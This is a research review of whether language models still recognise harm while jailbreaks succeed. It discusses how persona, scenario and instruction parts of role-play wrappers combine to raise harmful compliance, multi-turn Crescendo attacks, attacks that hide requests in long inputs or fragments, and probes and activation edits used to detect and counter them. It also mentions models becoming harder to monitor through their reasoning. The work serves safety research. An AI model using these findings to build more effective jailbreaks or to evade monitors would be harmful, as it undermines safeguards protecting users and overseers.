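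The contrast could also shrink because a wrapper makes the benign request look more harmful to the model, even if the harmful request looks as harmful as before. When the group tested wrappers on benign requests for its editing experiments, GPT-5.1 labelled between 20% and 43% of the unedited replies as harmful help. The wrappers may have pushed harmless requests toward dangerous content, or the judge may have mislabelled harmless replies. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations using their counts.

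In the main comparison, adding the wrapper also removed the system message in every model except Gemma, so the difference between plain and wrapped prompts can't be attributed entirely to the wrapper. Removing the message is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, because both lost it. The attack also works without this change. In a separate experiment that handled the system message the same way throughout, the attack still lowered average refusal in the three original models from 78.0% to 4.4%.

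### How persona, scenario and instructions combine

In that separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario containing the request, and a suffix with the task, the rules and the answer cue. They then tested all eight combinations on 457 request pairs.

On average, the three original models gave harmful help in response to 13.9% of the plain harmful requests. Adding only a persona raised this rate by 3.7 percentage points, only a scenario by 5.4 and only a suffix by 12.5. A scenario and a suffix together raised the rate to 65.8%, compared with the 31.8% expected if their separate effects added up. Adding the persona as well raised it to 80.2%.

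The scenario also works with a persona in place of the suffix. Together they reached 50.5%, while adding their separate effects would give 23.0%. Once the persona was present, the scenario and suffix no longer strengthened each other. Across all four models, their combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 35.0 points without a persona and fell short of it by 9.2 points with one. One plausible reading is that a fictional scenario does little until either a persona or a set of instructions directs the model to act on it.

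Of the 58,496 replies in this experiment, 9,302 have uncertain labels, and most of those are counted as harmful help. Even under the worst possible relabelling of these replies, adding a scenario to a suffix, or a suffix to a scenario, still increases harmful help, but the interaction between the two could be positive or negative.

Refusal rates alone would not have shown every difference between the prompts. Prompts with a persona and a scenario were refused about as often as prompts with a scenario and a suffix (23.6% and 23.7%), but those with a suffix produced harmful help at a rate 15 percentage points higher.

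The suffix provides better evidence about recognition than the request score does. It comes after the request, so the model's activations up to the end of the request are the same with or without it. Yet adding it to a scenario prompt raises harmful help from 19.3% to 65.8%. The model refused many requests without the suffix that it helped with once the suffix was added, so the activations on those requests must have contained enough information to produce a refusal. For those requests, the attack can't have succeeded by hiding the harm while the model read the request.

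This doesn't quite show that the model recognizes harm during the attack, because the model might combine that information into a judgment of harm only at later tokens, which the suffix does affect. This also covers only the part of the attack that follows the request, not the persona or the scenario.

### Edits that restore refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the activations at the start of the answer control refusal. While the model processed wrapped harmful requests, they added the missing part of the contrast, *r* − *d*, back to those activations. At the best layer and strength, refusal reached 100% under at least one wrapper in each of the three original models. Removing the plain contrast from the activations eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals of plain harmful requests.

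These figures are optimistic, because the group built and tested the edits on the same requests. Results for Qwen3 were also erratic. On AdvBench, the edit raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 under the military one.

The first version of the paper contains a stricter test on the three original models. The researchers used about half of the requests to measure how the harmful-minus-benign contrast in activations changes between a complete wrapper and one that places the request last. Subtracting that change where the answer starts raised the refusal rate on the other half from 0.6% to 78.6%. Random vectors of about the same length changed the rate by little more than one percentage point on average. Making the edit at the last five tokens of the request instead raised the rate by only 1.8 points.

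Editing activations at the answer-start tokens can therefore reverse the wrapper's effect, but it doesn't necessarily restore the effect of a harm judgment the model had already made. In a follow-up test with weaker settings, the complete edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, and the part of it along the model's ordinary refusal contrast raised it by 38.3 points alone. This kind of edit may simply push the model toward refusing, as adding a refusal direction does.

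#### What happens to benign requests

An edit that merely pushes the model toward refusal should affect benign requests too. The current version tests this with edits that target one prompt component at a time. For example, to counteract the scenario, the researchers moved the activations at the start of the answer toward their average for prompts without a scenario. The table shows the effect on AdvBench requests set aside for testing, in prompts with a scenario and suffix but no persona. Each figure is the rise in refusal in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

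| Model | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.9 | 0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse almost everything, so it clearly doesn't restore recognition selectively. The average for Llama is little better. The researchers describe their edits as a way to explain the attack, not as a defence.

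The average for Llama, however, combines very different results from neighbouring layers. At layer 13, the edit raised refusal by 87 points for harmful requests and 66 for benign ones. At layer 12, it raised refusal by 31 points for harmful requests and by less than one point for benign ones. If a similar edit makes a model refuse harmful requests but not benign ones in the same wrapper, something about the request must still be affecting the outcome. This is more informative than a high request score because it shows that the model can still use the difference between harmful and benign requests. However, the model may be responding to harmful vocabulary rather than judging harm, and two wrappers in one model are too few to generalize from.

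### Transplanting activations between prompts

Researchers can also copy activations from a prompt that the model refuses into one that it answers. Chowdhury and colleagues did this in Llama under the security-exercise wrapper. They ran a harmful request with the suffix but no scenario, then copied the outputs of three layer-15 attention heads, which move information between tokens, into the run with the scenario. On the held-out requests, refusal rose by 62.8 points and harmful help fell by 56.2. Copying in the opposite direction raised harmful help by only 20.5 points.

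The same transplant changed refusal of benign requests by at most 0.4 points. This is much better than the vector edits did, but the test may have been easier. The paired design suggests that each benign prompt received activations from its own benign counterpart, and if so, those activations contained no refusal to transfer.

The researchers also tested what these heads do. They compared instructions to carry out an activity with instructions to analyse it, and copied the heads' outputs from the first to the second. Harmful help fell by 44 to 59 points, as expected if the heads distinguish acting from analysing. But copying between two differently worded instructions to analyse also changed harmful help, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25 in another. The heads therefore influence refusal, but their role isn't clear. The researchers also leave open whether copying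 the outputs works through the contrast that the answer-start score measures.

#### A control with a benign donor

Transplanting an activation can restore refusal just by disrupting the attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) showed this with prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests restored refusal in 100% of cases. An average from benign requests did the same, so the effect did not depend on the average coming from harmful requests.

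Kwon then computed the average difference between the model's state while refusing plain requests and its state under attack, and added that difference to the model's state during the early part of the answer. On held-out requests, refusal rose from about zero to 74%, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. On benign requests under the same attack, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%. As with Llama's layer 12, the same addition had very different effects on harmful and benign requests, so the model could still use information about the request after the attack had begun.

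That result is less surprising for a prefill attack than for role-play, because the prefilled words, like an adversarial suffix, come after the request. Still, it shows how a transplant can provide evidence about recognition. Using a benign donor tests for disruption, and applying the same change to benign requests tests whether the model still distinguishes them from harmful ones.

#### From the plain request into its jailbreak version

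Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest edit to a model's activations that makes a particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. The two usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens in the plain request to align them. It then copies one interpretable feature at one token from the plain request to the jailbreak, chosen to bring the model's prediction for the first word of its answer closer to its prediction for the plain request. It repeats this step until the model refuses.

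In Llama-3.1-8B, this took about six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. In early layers, the most effective changes were on the tokens of the user's message. In later layers, they were almost entirely on punctuation and the template tokens before the answer.

This helps to explain why editing the request tokens had so little effect in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. They edited the middle layers, where the information that matters for refusal may already have moved to the template. But the early-layer result also casts some doubt on the idea that the jailbreak leaves the model's reading of the request unchanged. If changing that reading can restore refusal, the jailbreak may have altered something important in it. However, the jailbreaks that LOCA handles can reword the request as well as add text around it, so the model may have read different words.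 Running LOCA only on role-play prompts that contain the original request would show whether the role-play text alone has this effect.

#### Does the transplant affect judgment or refusal?

None of these transplants shows whether the activations that restore refusal represent harm or just the decision to refuse. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tried to separate the two in an attack that moves an affirmative opening from inside the user's message to just after it. They found influential attention heads by swapping the outputs of single heads between the refused and successful versions. Switching those heads off showed that some, which they call safety heads, suppress harmful answers, while others, called continuation heads, promote continuing the text. In Llama-2-7B, amplifying three safety heads cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench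 from 16.0% to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

Deng and colleagues then amplified safety heads during the reply inversion task, in which a model must give the agreeable answer when it recognizes harm. The heads behaved differently across model families, so a head that restores refusal in one model may not carry a judgment of harm in another. Nobody has yet reported the same test on the three Llama heads from the role-play study.

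Another possible explanation is that a wrapper draws attention away from the request, as adversarial suffixes do. Ben-Tov and colleagues made most failed suffix attacks succeed by copying attention outputs at the template tokens from successful ones. For harmful wrappers, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that attention shifts toward the wrapper about as much when the model refuses as when it complies. Removing selected attention heads still reduced compliance while mostly preserving benign behaviour.

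Stopping a role-play attack may also take more than one kind of edit. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which includes non-transformer language models, a role-play attack still succeeded 38.0% of the time after amplifying refusal alone and 79.5% of the time after suppressing the persona alone. Doing both reduced its success to 17.5%. Refusals of harmless but provocative prompts didn't increase, because a detector triggered the edits only when it found a persona attack, and it found none in those prompts. The lack of extra refusals therefore reflects the detector's accuracy and doesn't show that the edited model could tell harmful role-play from harmless role-play.

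## Harm recognition over long conversations

In a long-conversation attack, the harmful request may never appear in a single message. The last message can be a few harmless-looking words asking for more detail about something the model said earlier. Having the model judge that message alone in a separate context means little, so an experimenter has to quote the whole conversation to get a useful comparison. It is also harder to choose where to measure activations, because there may be no plain request whose last token is the obvious place.

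### The same answer after more or less history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* by measuring the model's final answer instead. The Microsoft group saved conversations in which the gradual Crescendo attack had succeeded and replayed them to the model with different amounts of history.

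Suppose a conversation has *n* turns, each made up of a user message *p* and a reply *r*. Keeping only the last *k* turns gives the input

*x*ₖ = *p*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁, *r*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ

For each *k*, the researchers recorded the activations on the tokens of the final reply, *r*ₙ. The reply is identical every time, so any change in its activations must come from the text before it. The model processes only the last message and the reply when *k* = 1, and the whole attack when *k* = *n*.

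They did this with five conversations on two versions of Llama-3-8B, the ordinary chat model and one with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to represent harmful text very differently so that it can't continue writing it. In its developers' tests, this defence cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against it 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers carried out the five replayed attacks by hand because the automated judge did not always classify successes as they did.

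The probe used to measure harm in each model was a small neural network trained on the answer tokens of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes classified 99.7% of test tokens correctly in the ordinary model and 99.9% in the hardened one.

In both models, the probe tended to label a smaller share of the final reply's tokens harmful as the history grew. The share usually fell sharply as soon as the researchers added a second turn. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the full history, the models represented the replies as closer to harmless text than to harmful text. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message looks harmful enough to move the model out of a "benign" region. In their account, the model has enough context by the last turn to write the harmful answer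 but still represents that answer as harmless.

### What the controls rule out

The group then changed what came before the final reply in three other ways.

| Text before the final reply | Share of its tokens labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | Low |
| Same conversation, pasted into one user message | Nearly the same |
| Full conversation, with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
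| Only an explicit harmful request | Much higher in every conversation |

Pasting the history into one message removed the markers between turns but made almost no difference, so the probes weren't failing just because they had never seen a conversation with several turns. It also didn't matter whether the earlier replies appeared as the model's own words. This doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that models rate the same action as safer when it appears in their own turn, because the control moved only the history. The final reply, which the probes were scoring, stayed in the model's turn.

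The researchers masked the model's earlier replies to test whether that harmless-sounding text makes the final answer look harmless. It apparently did in some conversations, but they suspect that the user's messages mattered more in others.

The explicit request had the most consistent effect, but it is hard to interpret. It shows that the probe can label these replies harmful, so their wording isn't the problem. However, the probe learned from exchanges like this, in which a harmful answer follows an explicit request. Its score could therefore be high because the request made the model register more harm, or only because the request made the input more like the probe's training data.

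The main result could mean that the conversation history leads the model to represent its answer as less harmful. It could also mean that the model represents the answer as just as harmful as before, but in a form that a probe trained on single-turn exchanges doesn't detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, cautioning that the probes may capture "some other difference between the training and Crescendo representations" instead of the model's representation of harmfulness.

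The way the researchers trained the probes makes this a real concern. They labeled every token of a harmful answer "harmful", including words like "the". To label such a word correctly, a probe has to rely on what the word's activation carries over from the surrounding text, and in training the preceding text was always a single prompt. The researchers also appear to have split individual tokens at random between training and test data. If so, tokens from the same answer could be in both, and the 99.7% is weaker evidence of how well the probe handles a new answer, let alone a new kind of conversation.

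The hardened model's developers trained it to separate the same two datasets that supplied the probe's examples, so the probe for that model may detect whether the defence has been triggered rather than whether the model registers harm. The ordinary model showed the same trend without that training, so this can't fully explain the trend.

Testing the same harmful answers after unrelated conversation would help separate the two readings. If an answer also scored lower after several turns about gardening, the drop would have little to do with the attack's gradual escalation. The probe's false-alarm rate on harmless answers at each value of *k* would also help. Even if the model did register less harm, that would not necessarily be an error, since an account of improvised weapons means something different after a history lesson than after a request for a manual.

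### A probe's meaning can change with the conversation

Lampinen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a probe can stop measuring what it measured at the start of a conversation. In their opposite-day test, factuality and ethics probes reversed within three turns. They used the same method to follow a factuality probe through longer conversations.

At each point in a replayed conversation, they added a yes/no question and an answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation on the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have chosen. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the margin over a set of questions is

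margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

where *a*ᵢ⁺ is the correct answer and *a*ᵢ⁻ the wrong one. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe now tends to score wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

The margin, which is the difference between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, is a better measure than the number of answers that pass a fixed cutoff. A conversation that lowers every score by the same amount can change that number but not the margin. One conversation lowered the scores of both correct and incorrect answers, and the margin still showed that their order had reversed.

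After the opposite-day test, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first probes tracked whichever answer the model considered appropriate, which is normally the true one. They refitted the factuality probe with opposite-day examples to separate truth from appropriateness, but did not use the ethics probe in the later experiments. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

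In both conversations, the margin became negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly, and the table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
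| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Other models had written these conversations, but the results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies. Replaying text can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a live conversation, at least for this kind of measurement.

The change was also easy to reverse. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the scores part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and had not lost its knowledge. Openly fictional stories had a weaker effect, which fits this explanation because the model wrote about a character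 without having to speak as one. The effect also depended on the model's size, with little change in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

#### What this means for harm probes

If harm probes behave the same way, a low score late in a conversation could mean that the model has taken on a role in which helping is appropriate. The partial recovery after the chakras conversation suggests that the model might still have the information needed to classify the request as harmful in another role.

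Test items for a probe need to concern the same topic as the attack, because the probe's results on general questions can stay stable even when its results on that topic change. A researcher might insert an unrelated harmful request late in an attack, find that the probe still flags it, and conclude that the probe works in that context. Gemma's factuality probe would have passed that kind of check while giving reversed results on the conversation's topic.

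The evidence about harm probes is indirect, because the researchers tested only factuality in the long conversations. They also measured activations on an answer already in the conversation, so they couldn't easily test whether those activations affect what the model says. In a separate test, they edited activations before the answer, along a direction that normally makes the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same edit made it say "no" more often. An edit that restores refusal in a short prompt might therefore have a different effect in a long conversation.

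Two later studies suggest the reversal is less general than it may seem. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and gave it false statements those figures would have believed. Prompting the model to play the part changed what it said but had little effect on how true it represented the statements to be. Even fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the statements' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The role did have some effect, since falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

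The many earlier replies in the chakras conversation, in which the model had already committed itself to the claims, probably explain the different results better than the placement of the text does. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn and Lampinen's group placed the answers in the model's, but moving the statements to the model's turn made no significant difference.

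The probe's training data also matters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models, including Gemma 3 27B, that were playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers placed a true and a false answer under the same character prompt. The group traced the failures to properties that usually accompany truth in training data, such as following instructions or being the more likely answer. The best overall performance came from a simple linear probe they trained on basic facts and on examples in which the true answer went against an instruction.

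Some reversals may therefore come from a probe that never measured truth. A harm probe may likewise have learned to predict refusal, in which case it will stop detecting harm whenever an attack succeeds. Better training data doesn't prevent every reversal. The opposite-day examples had already separated truth from the expected answer in one setting, but the refitted probe still reversed in the longer conversations.

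### Separating a faulty probe from lost recognition

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that a purely technical failure can be large. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, then hid harmful requests in up to about a million tokens of ordinary code.

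The simplest probe tested averages the scores it gives to each token. It missed 13.7% of attacks on short inputs and 99.1% on long ones, because averaging over a long input dilutes the scores of the harmful tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone, even though the request's tokens still score 10.

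The table shows how well several probes performed, and how well Gemini 2.5 Flash itself did when the researchers asked it to judge each input. The last two columns cover conversations about security, which include both harmless ones and attacks that start out harmless or ambiguous and become openly malicious over several turns.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long-input attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
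|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

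An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but in a very long input the harmful tokens can still have too little influence. A short-window version scores ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so the length of the surrounding text matters much less. Trained without any long examples, it missed 3.0% of long-input attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs. A design from AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, missed 4.8% of the attacks. Training on long inputs reduced the miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources.

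The two linear probes give the most direct evidence that the fault lay in the measurement. They are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. Changing that method cut the share of missed long-input attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the signal must already have been in the activations. It also raised false alarms on harmless long inputs from 0.5% to 13.6%, but that increase is far too small to explain the improvement. A researcher with only the averaging probe could easily have concluded that Gemini stops recognizing harm in long inputs.

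#### Escalation is harder to repair

The same remedies helped less with escalating conversations. The short-window probe missed 26.3% of them, about three times its rate for short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Training on long inputs didn't solve the problem either. The linear probe with the highest moving average missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, so it barely distinguished the two. Small differences in the last column are unreliable because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, in which the gap between 4.9% and 11.5% would be four conversations.

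These figures allow a rough estimate of carry-over because Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the model that the probes monitor and one of the classifiers. When asked directly in a separate context, it flagged 86.5% of the escalating attacks. The short-window probe, which uses the model's activations on the conversation itself, flagged 73.7%. By the overlap rule, between 60.2% and 73.7% of the attacks were flagged both ways. Carry-over is that overlap divided by the 86.5% flagged in the separate context, which gives between 70% and 85%.

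That estimate generously counts every flag from the probe as recognition. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on labelled attacks, and it may pick up information that Gemini never uses to judge harm. Both the probe and Gemini also raised some false alarms. On the other hand, a better probe might catch some of the attacks that this one missed. The researchers did not select specifically for conversations in which Gemini had complied, so carry-over could be lower for successful attacks.

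Diluted scores cannot explain the drop in the Crescendo replays, because Bullwinkel and colleagues scored each token of the final reply separately and counted only that reply, so a longer history did not add tokens to an average. Their conversations were also only a few turns long. Both studies have the broader problem of using a probe on text unlike its training data, and the Gemini results suggest that escalation remains difficult even when the training data includes it.

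### A different trend in the user's messages

Harm becomes easier to detect as the conversation goes on when researchers measure the attacker's messages instead of the model's reply. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo and two other automated multi-turn attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured activations at the last token of each user message, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track harmfulness instead of refusal.

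They fitted one harmfulness direction on single requests and another on the final messages of multi-turn conversations, using 100 pairs of goals, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic. They then tested both directions on conversations about goals not used for fitting, and measured the results by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

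Both directions generally separated the two groups better in later turns than in early ones, and the multi-turn direction did best. Removing the history usually made the separation worse, so the model's representation of the last message depended on the earlier ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

This result and the replay results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose that in single-turn exchanges, harmful texts score 5 and harmless ones 1, and a probe uses a cutoff of 3. In a long conversation, the scores might fall to 2 for harmful texts and −2 for harmless ones. The probe would then label nothing harmful, as it tended to do in the replays, but every harmful text would still score above every harmless one, giving a perfect AUROC. Bullwinkel's group counted the tokens that passed a fixed boundary,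 so they couldn't tell whether all the scores had shifted or harmful and harmless texts had stopped scoring differently.

The two studies also measured different things at different points in the conversation. A model could register that the user is asking for something harmful and then represent its own answer as ordinary text. The results from the compressed conversations are consistent with this. Pasting the history into one message hardly changed the scores of the reply, but it generally made harm harder to detect at the end of the user's message.

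However, the rising separation is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. Unlike in the replays, the text changes from turn to turn, and Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. Later messages aren't always more explicit, though. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), as conversations went on, a safety classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the models' replies became less safe.

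The harmless test goals, such as finding the Hollywood Walk of Fame and cooking a turkey in a roasting bag, were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. A direction could separate a conversation about turkey from one about smuggling by topic alone, and a longer history provides more information about the topic. The paired training goals reduce this problem when fitting the direction, but not when testing it.

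The multi-turn direction may also partly detect the attacker's style. Directions fitted on the three attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarities, and one method's direction had little in common with the other two. If they captured only harmfulness, they should point roughly the same way. The directions still worked to some extent on conversations from the other methods, which suggests that they share some signal of harm alongside features of the particular attack.

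### Harm that the model has to piece together

Reasoning traces offer another way to study harm recognition in long inputs, without a probe. The attacks in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* scatter fragments across one long prompt rather than a conversation. As in gradual attacks, the harm becomes clear only when the model connects several pieces of text.

Length alone did little to make models fulfill harmful requests. When the complete request appeared somewhere in a document of about 64,000 tokens, 15 models avoided fulfilling it in 95% of cases on average. When they had to infer the request from fragments in the document, the average was about 42%. It was still only about 55% when they were given the fragments without the surrounding document, so most of the difference comes from having to infer the request.

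For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers sorted the unsafe responses by whether the model recognized the reconstructed goal as harmful in its reasoning trace. They used inputs of about 16,000 tokens and three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Unsafe, harm not recognized | Unsafe, harm recognized | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% | 311 characters |
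| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% | 1,949 characters |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3,884 characters |

Both explanations of a successful attack therefore occur in the same model and on the same kind of attack. Harm recognition appeared in the trace for about 22% of unsafe responses at low effort and close to 45% at medium and high effort. Even the higher share is much lower than the nearly 80% that Mao and colleagues found for ordinary jailbreak prompts, though they used different models and a different judge.

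When the fragments described a harmless goal on a similar subject, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed it correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, so an inability to combine fragments doesn't explain the failures.

The low-effort result is less certain because a trace of 311 characters is only a few sentences, which leaves little room to mention harm even if the model has recognized it. Some of the apparent gain in recognition at higher effort could come from the model writing down more of what it already recognized at low effort. But the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 76%, so the extra reasoning must also have either helped the model recognize the harm or made it more likely to act on it.

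## Designing an experiment that measures recognition inside the attack

Measuring carry-over takes three records of the same attack: how the model judges it in a separate context, what a readout finds during the attack, and whether the model helps. No study covered so far collected all three. Ding and colleagues recorded separate judgments and behaviour in their SAGE experiment, while the studies of reasoning traces recorded behaviour and statements made under attack. One experiment could collect all three records with existing methods.

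### The items

The experimenter starts with 200 harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, and pairs each with a matched benign request. For example, a pair might consist of how to get into a neighbour's locked house and how to get into one's own. The experimenter sends every request to the model both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak, as in the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, which makes 800 prompts for one wrapper.

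Before looking at any results, the experimenter divides the pairs into a development set, a checking set and a test set. The development set is for fitting probes and choosing layers and question wordings. Related requests have to stay in the same set. In *Represented but misread*, a study of whether language models can tell human writing from AI writing, Laubrock (2026) kept each human text in the same group as the AI texts derived from it, so that no classifier could succeed just by recognizing the topic.

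The experimenter should sample several answers to each attack prompt, because a single answer is not a reliable record of behaviour. They should also decide in advance how to score the answers, for example by counting the model as compliant if most of them give harmful help. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sent four models 300 requests in three wordings each. The two Claude models behaved consistently across wordings 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 75%.

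### Branching

Asking a model about harm in the middle of an attack can change what it does next. Branching avoids this problem. The experimenter copies the conversation at a chosen point and lets the model answer normally in one copy. In the other, she adds the harm question and records the verdict. Because the copies are separate, the question can't affect the behaviour she measures in the first.

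This works even without access to the model's weights, because sending the same conversation twice, once with the question added at the end, has the same effect. The two copies also have the same activations until their texts diverge.

The branch point determines what the question measures. Branching at the end of the attack, before the model has written anything, tests whether the model can recognize the harm when it is about to start helping. Branching after the first 32 tokens of the answer tests whether it recognizes the harm once it has begun writing the harmful text. In a long conversation, the experimenter can branch after every user message to see at which turn the verdict changes. At later branch points, the model is also judging its own output, which introduces the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rate their own actions, so the main result should come from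 the earliest branch point.

When the attack has the model play a persona, the harm question should ask about facts instead of right and wrong, for example "Could following the request above injure someone or break the law?"

### What branching leaves unsolved

Asking the question still changes the model's state in that branch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a different property, whether a model believes it is being tested. It points out that a follow-up question lets the model reread the full context and combine clues it had not combined while writing its answer. The experimenter also has to trust the model to report honestly. Both problems also arise when the question is about harm.

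Branching also misses part of the computation that produces the normal answer. If the question goes at the end of the user's message, the template tokens that open the answer come after it, so their activations differ from those in the copy without the question. The adversarial suffixes studied by Ben-Tov and colleagues weaken the request's influence at these same tokens. A model under such an attack might still answer the branched question correctly, because the question makes it attend to the request again. The experiment would then detect recognition that had no effect on the normal answer.

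The opposite error is also possible, since a model can represent something and still answer wrongly about it. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models and their post-trained assistant versions. The probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In the two model families with published checkpoints from each training stage, he swapped activations between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the question and answer cue, which came after the text, transferred the change that training had made to the answers, while swapping those at the text did not. A "no" to the branched question may therefore reflect how the model handles the question, even if it represented the harm in the request.

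The experimenter can at least measure how much the question disturbs the model. After the verdict, she lets the question branch continue to an answer and compares how often the model complies there and in the undisturbed copy. Suppose the model helps with 80% of the attacks in the undisturbed copy, 30% after the harm question and 78% after a neutral one. The harm question has then started something that wasn't affecting the model's behaviour before, and the verdict may be part of it. If the model instead says "yes, harmful" and still helps about 80% of the time, the verdict made little difference, so a failure to notice the harm can't explain the low refusal rate in the undisturbed copy.

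### What each readout disturbs and assumes

No single readout is good enough, but their weaknesses differ.

| Readout | What it disturbs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question | The whole task, since the model classifies a quoted attack instead of responding to it | The model would judge the attack the same way while responding |
| Branched question | Everything after the branch point in its own copy | The model had registered the harm before the question, and answers honestly |
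| Reasoning text | Nothing, if the model writes a trace anyway | The model writes down what it registers, and means it |
| Probe | Nothing | The probe measures the same property inside the wrapper as in its training data |
| Activations translated into text | Nothing | The translation describes the activation and adds nothing of its own |

Asking the model whether a request is harmful is more likely to prompt recognition that wasn't there than to miss recognition that was, except when a persona encourages lying. A reasoning trace is more likely to miss recognition, and a probe can err in either direction. Agreement between a branched question and a probe is stronger evidence than agreement between two branched questions, because the same disturbance could have produced both answers to the questions.

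Reasoning traces may also be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in its staff's ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. An experiment that relied on traces alone could show a drop in recognition between model generations even if the newer model recognized harm just as often but wrote it down less. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for reading activations directly.

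### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. Newer methods turn an activation into a description in ordinary language. Anthropic already uses these methods in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

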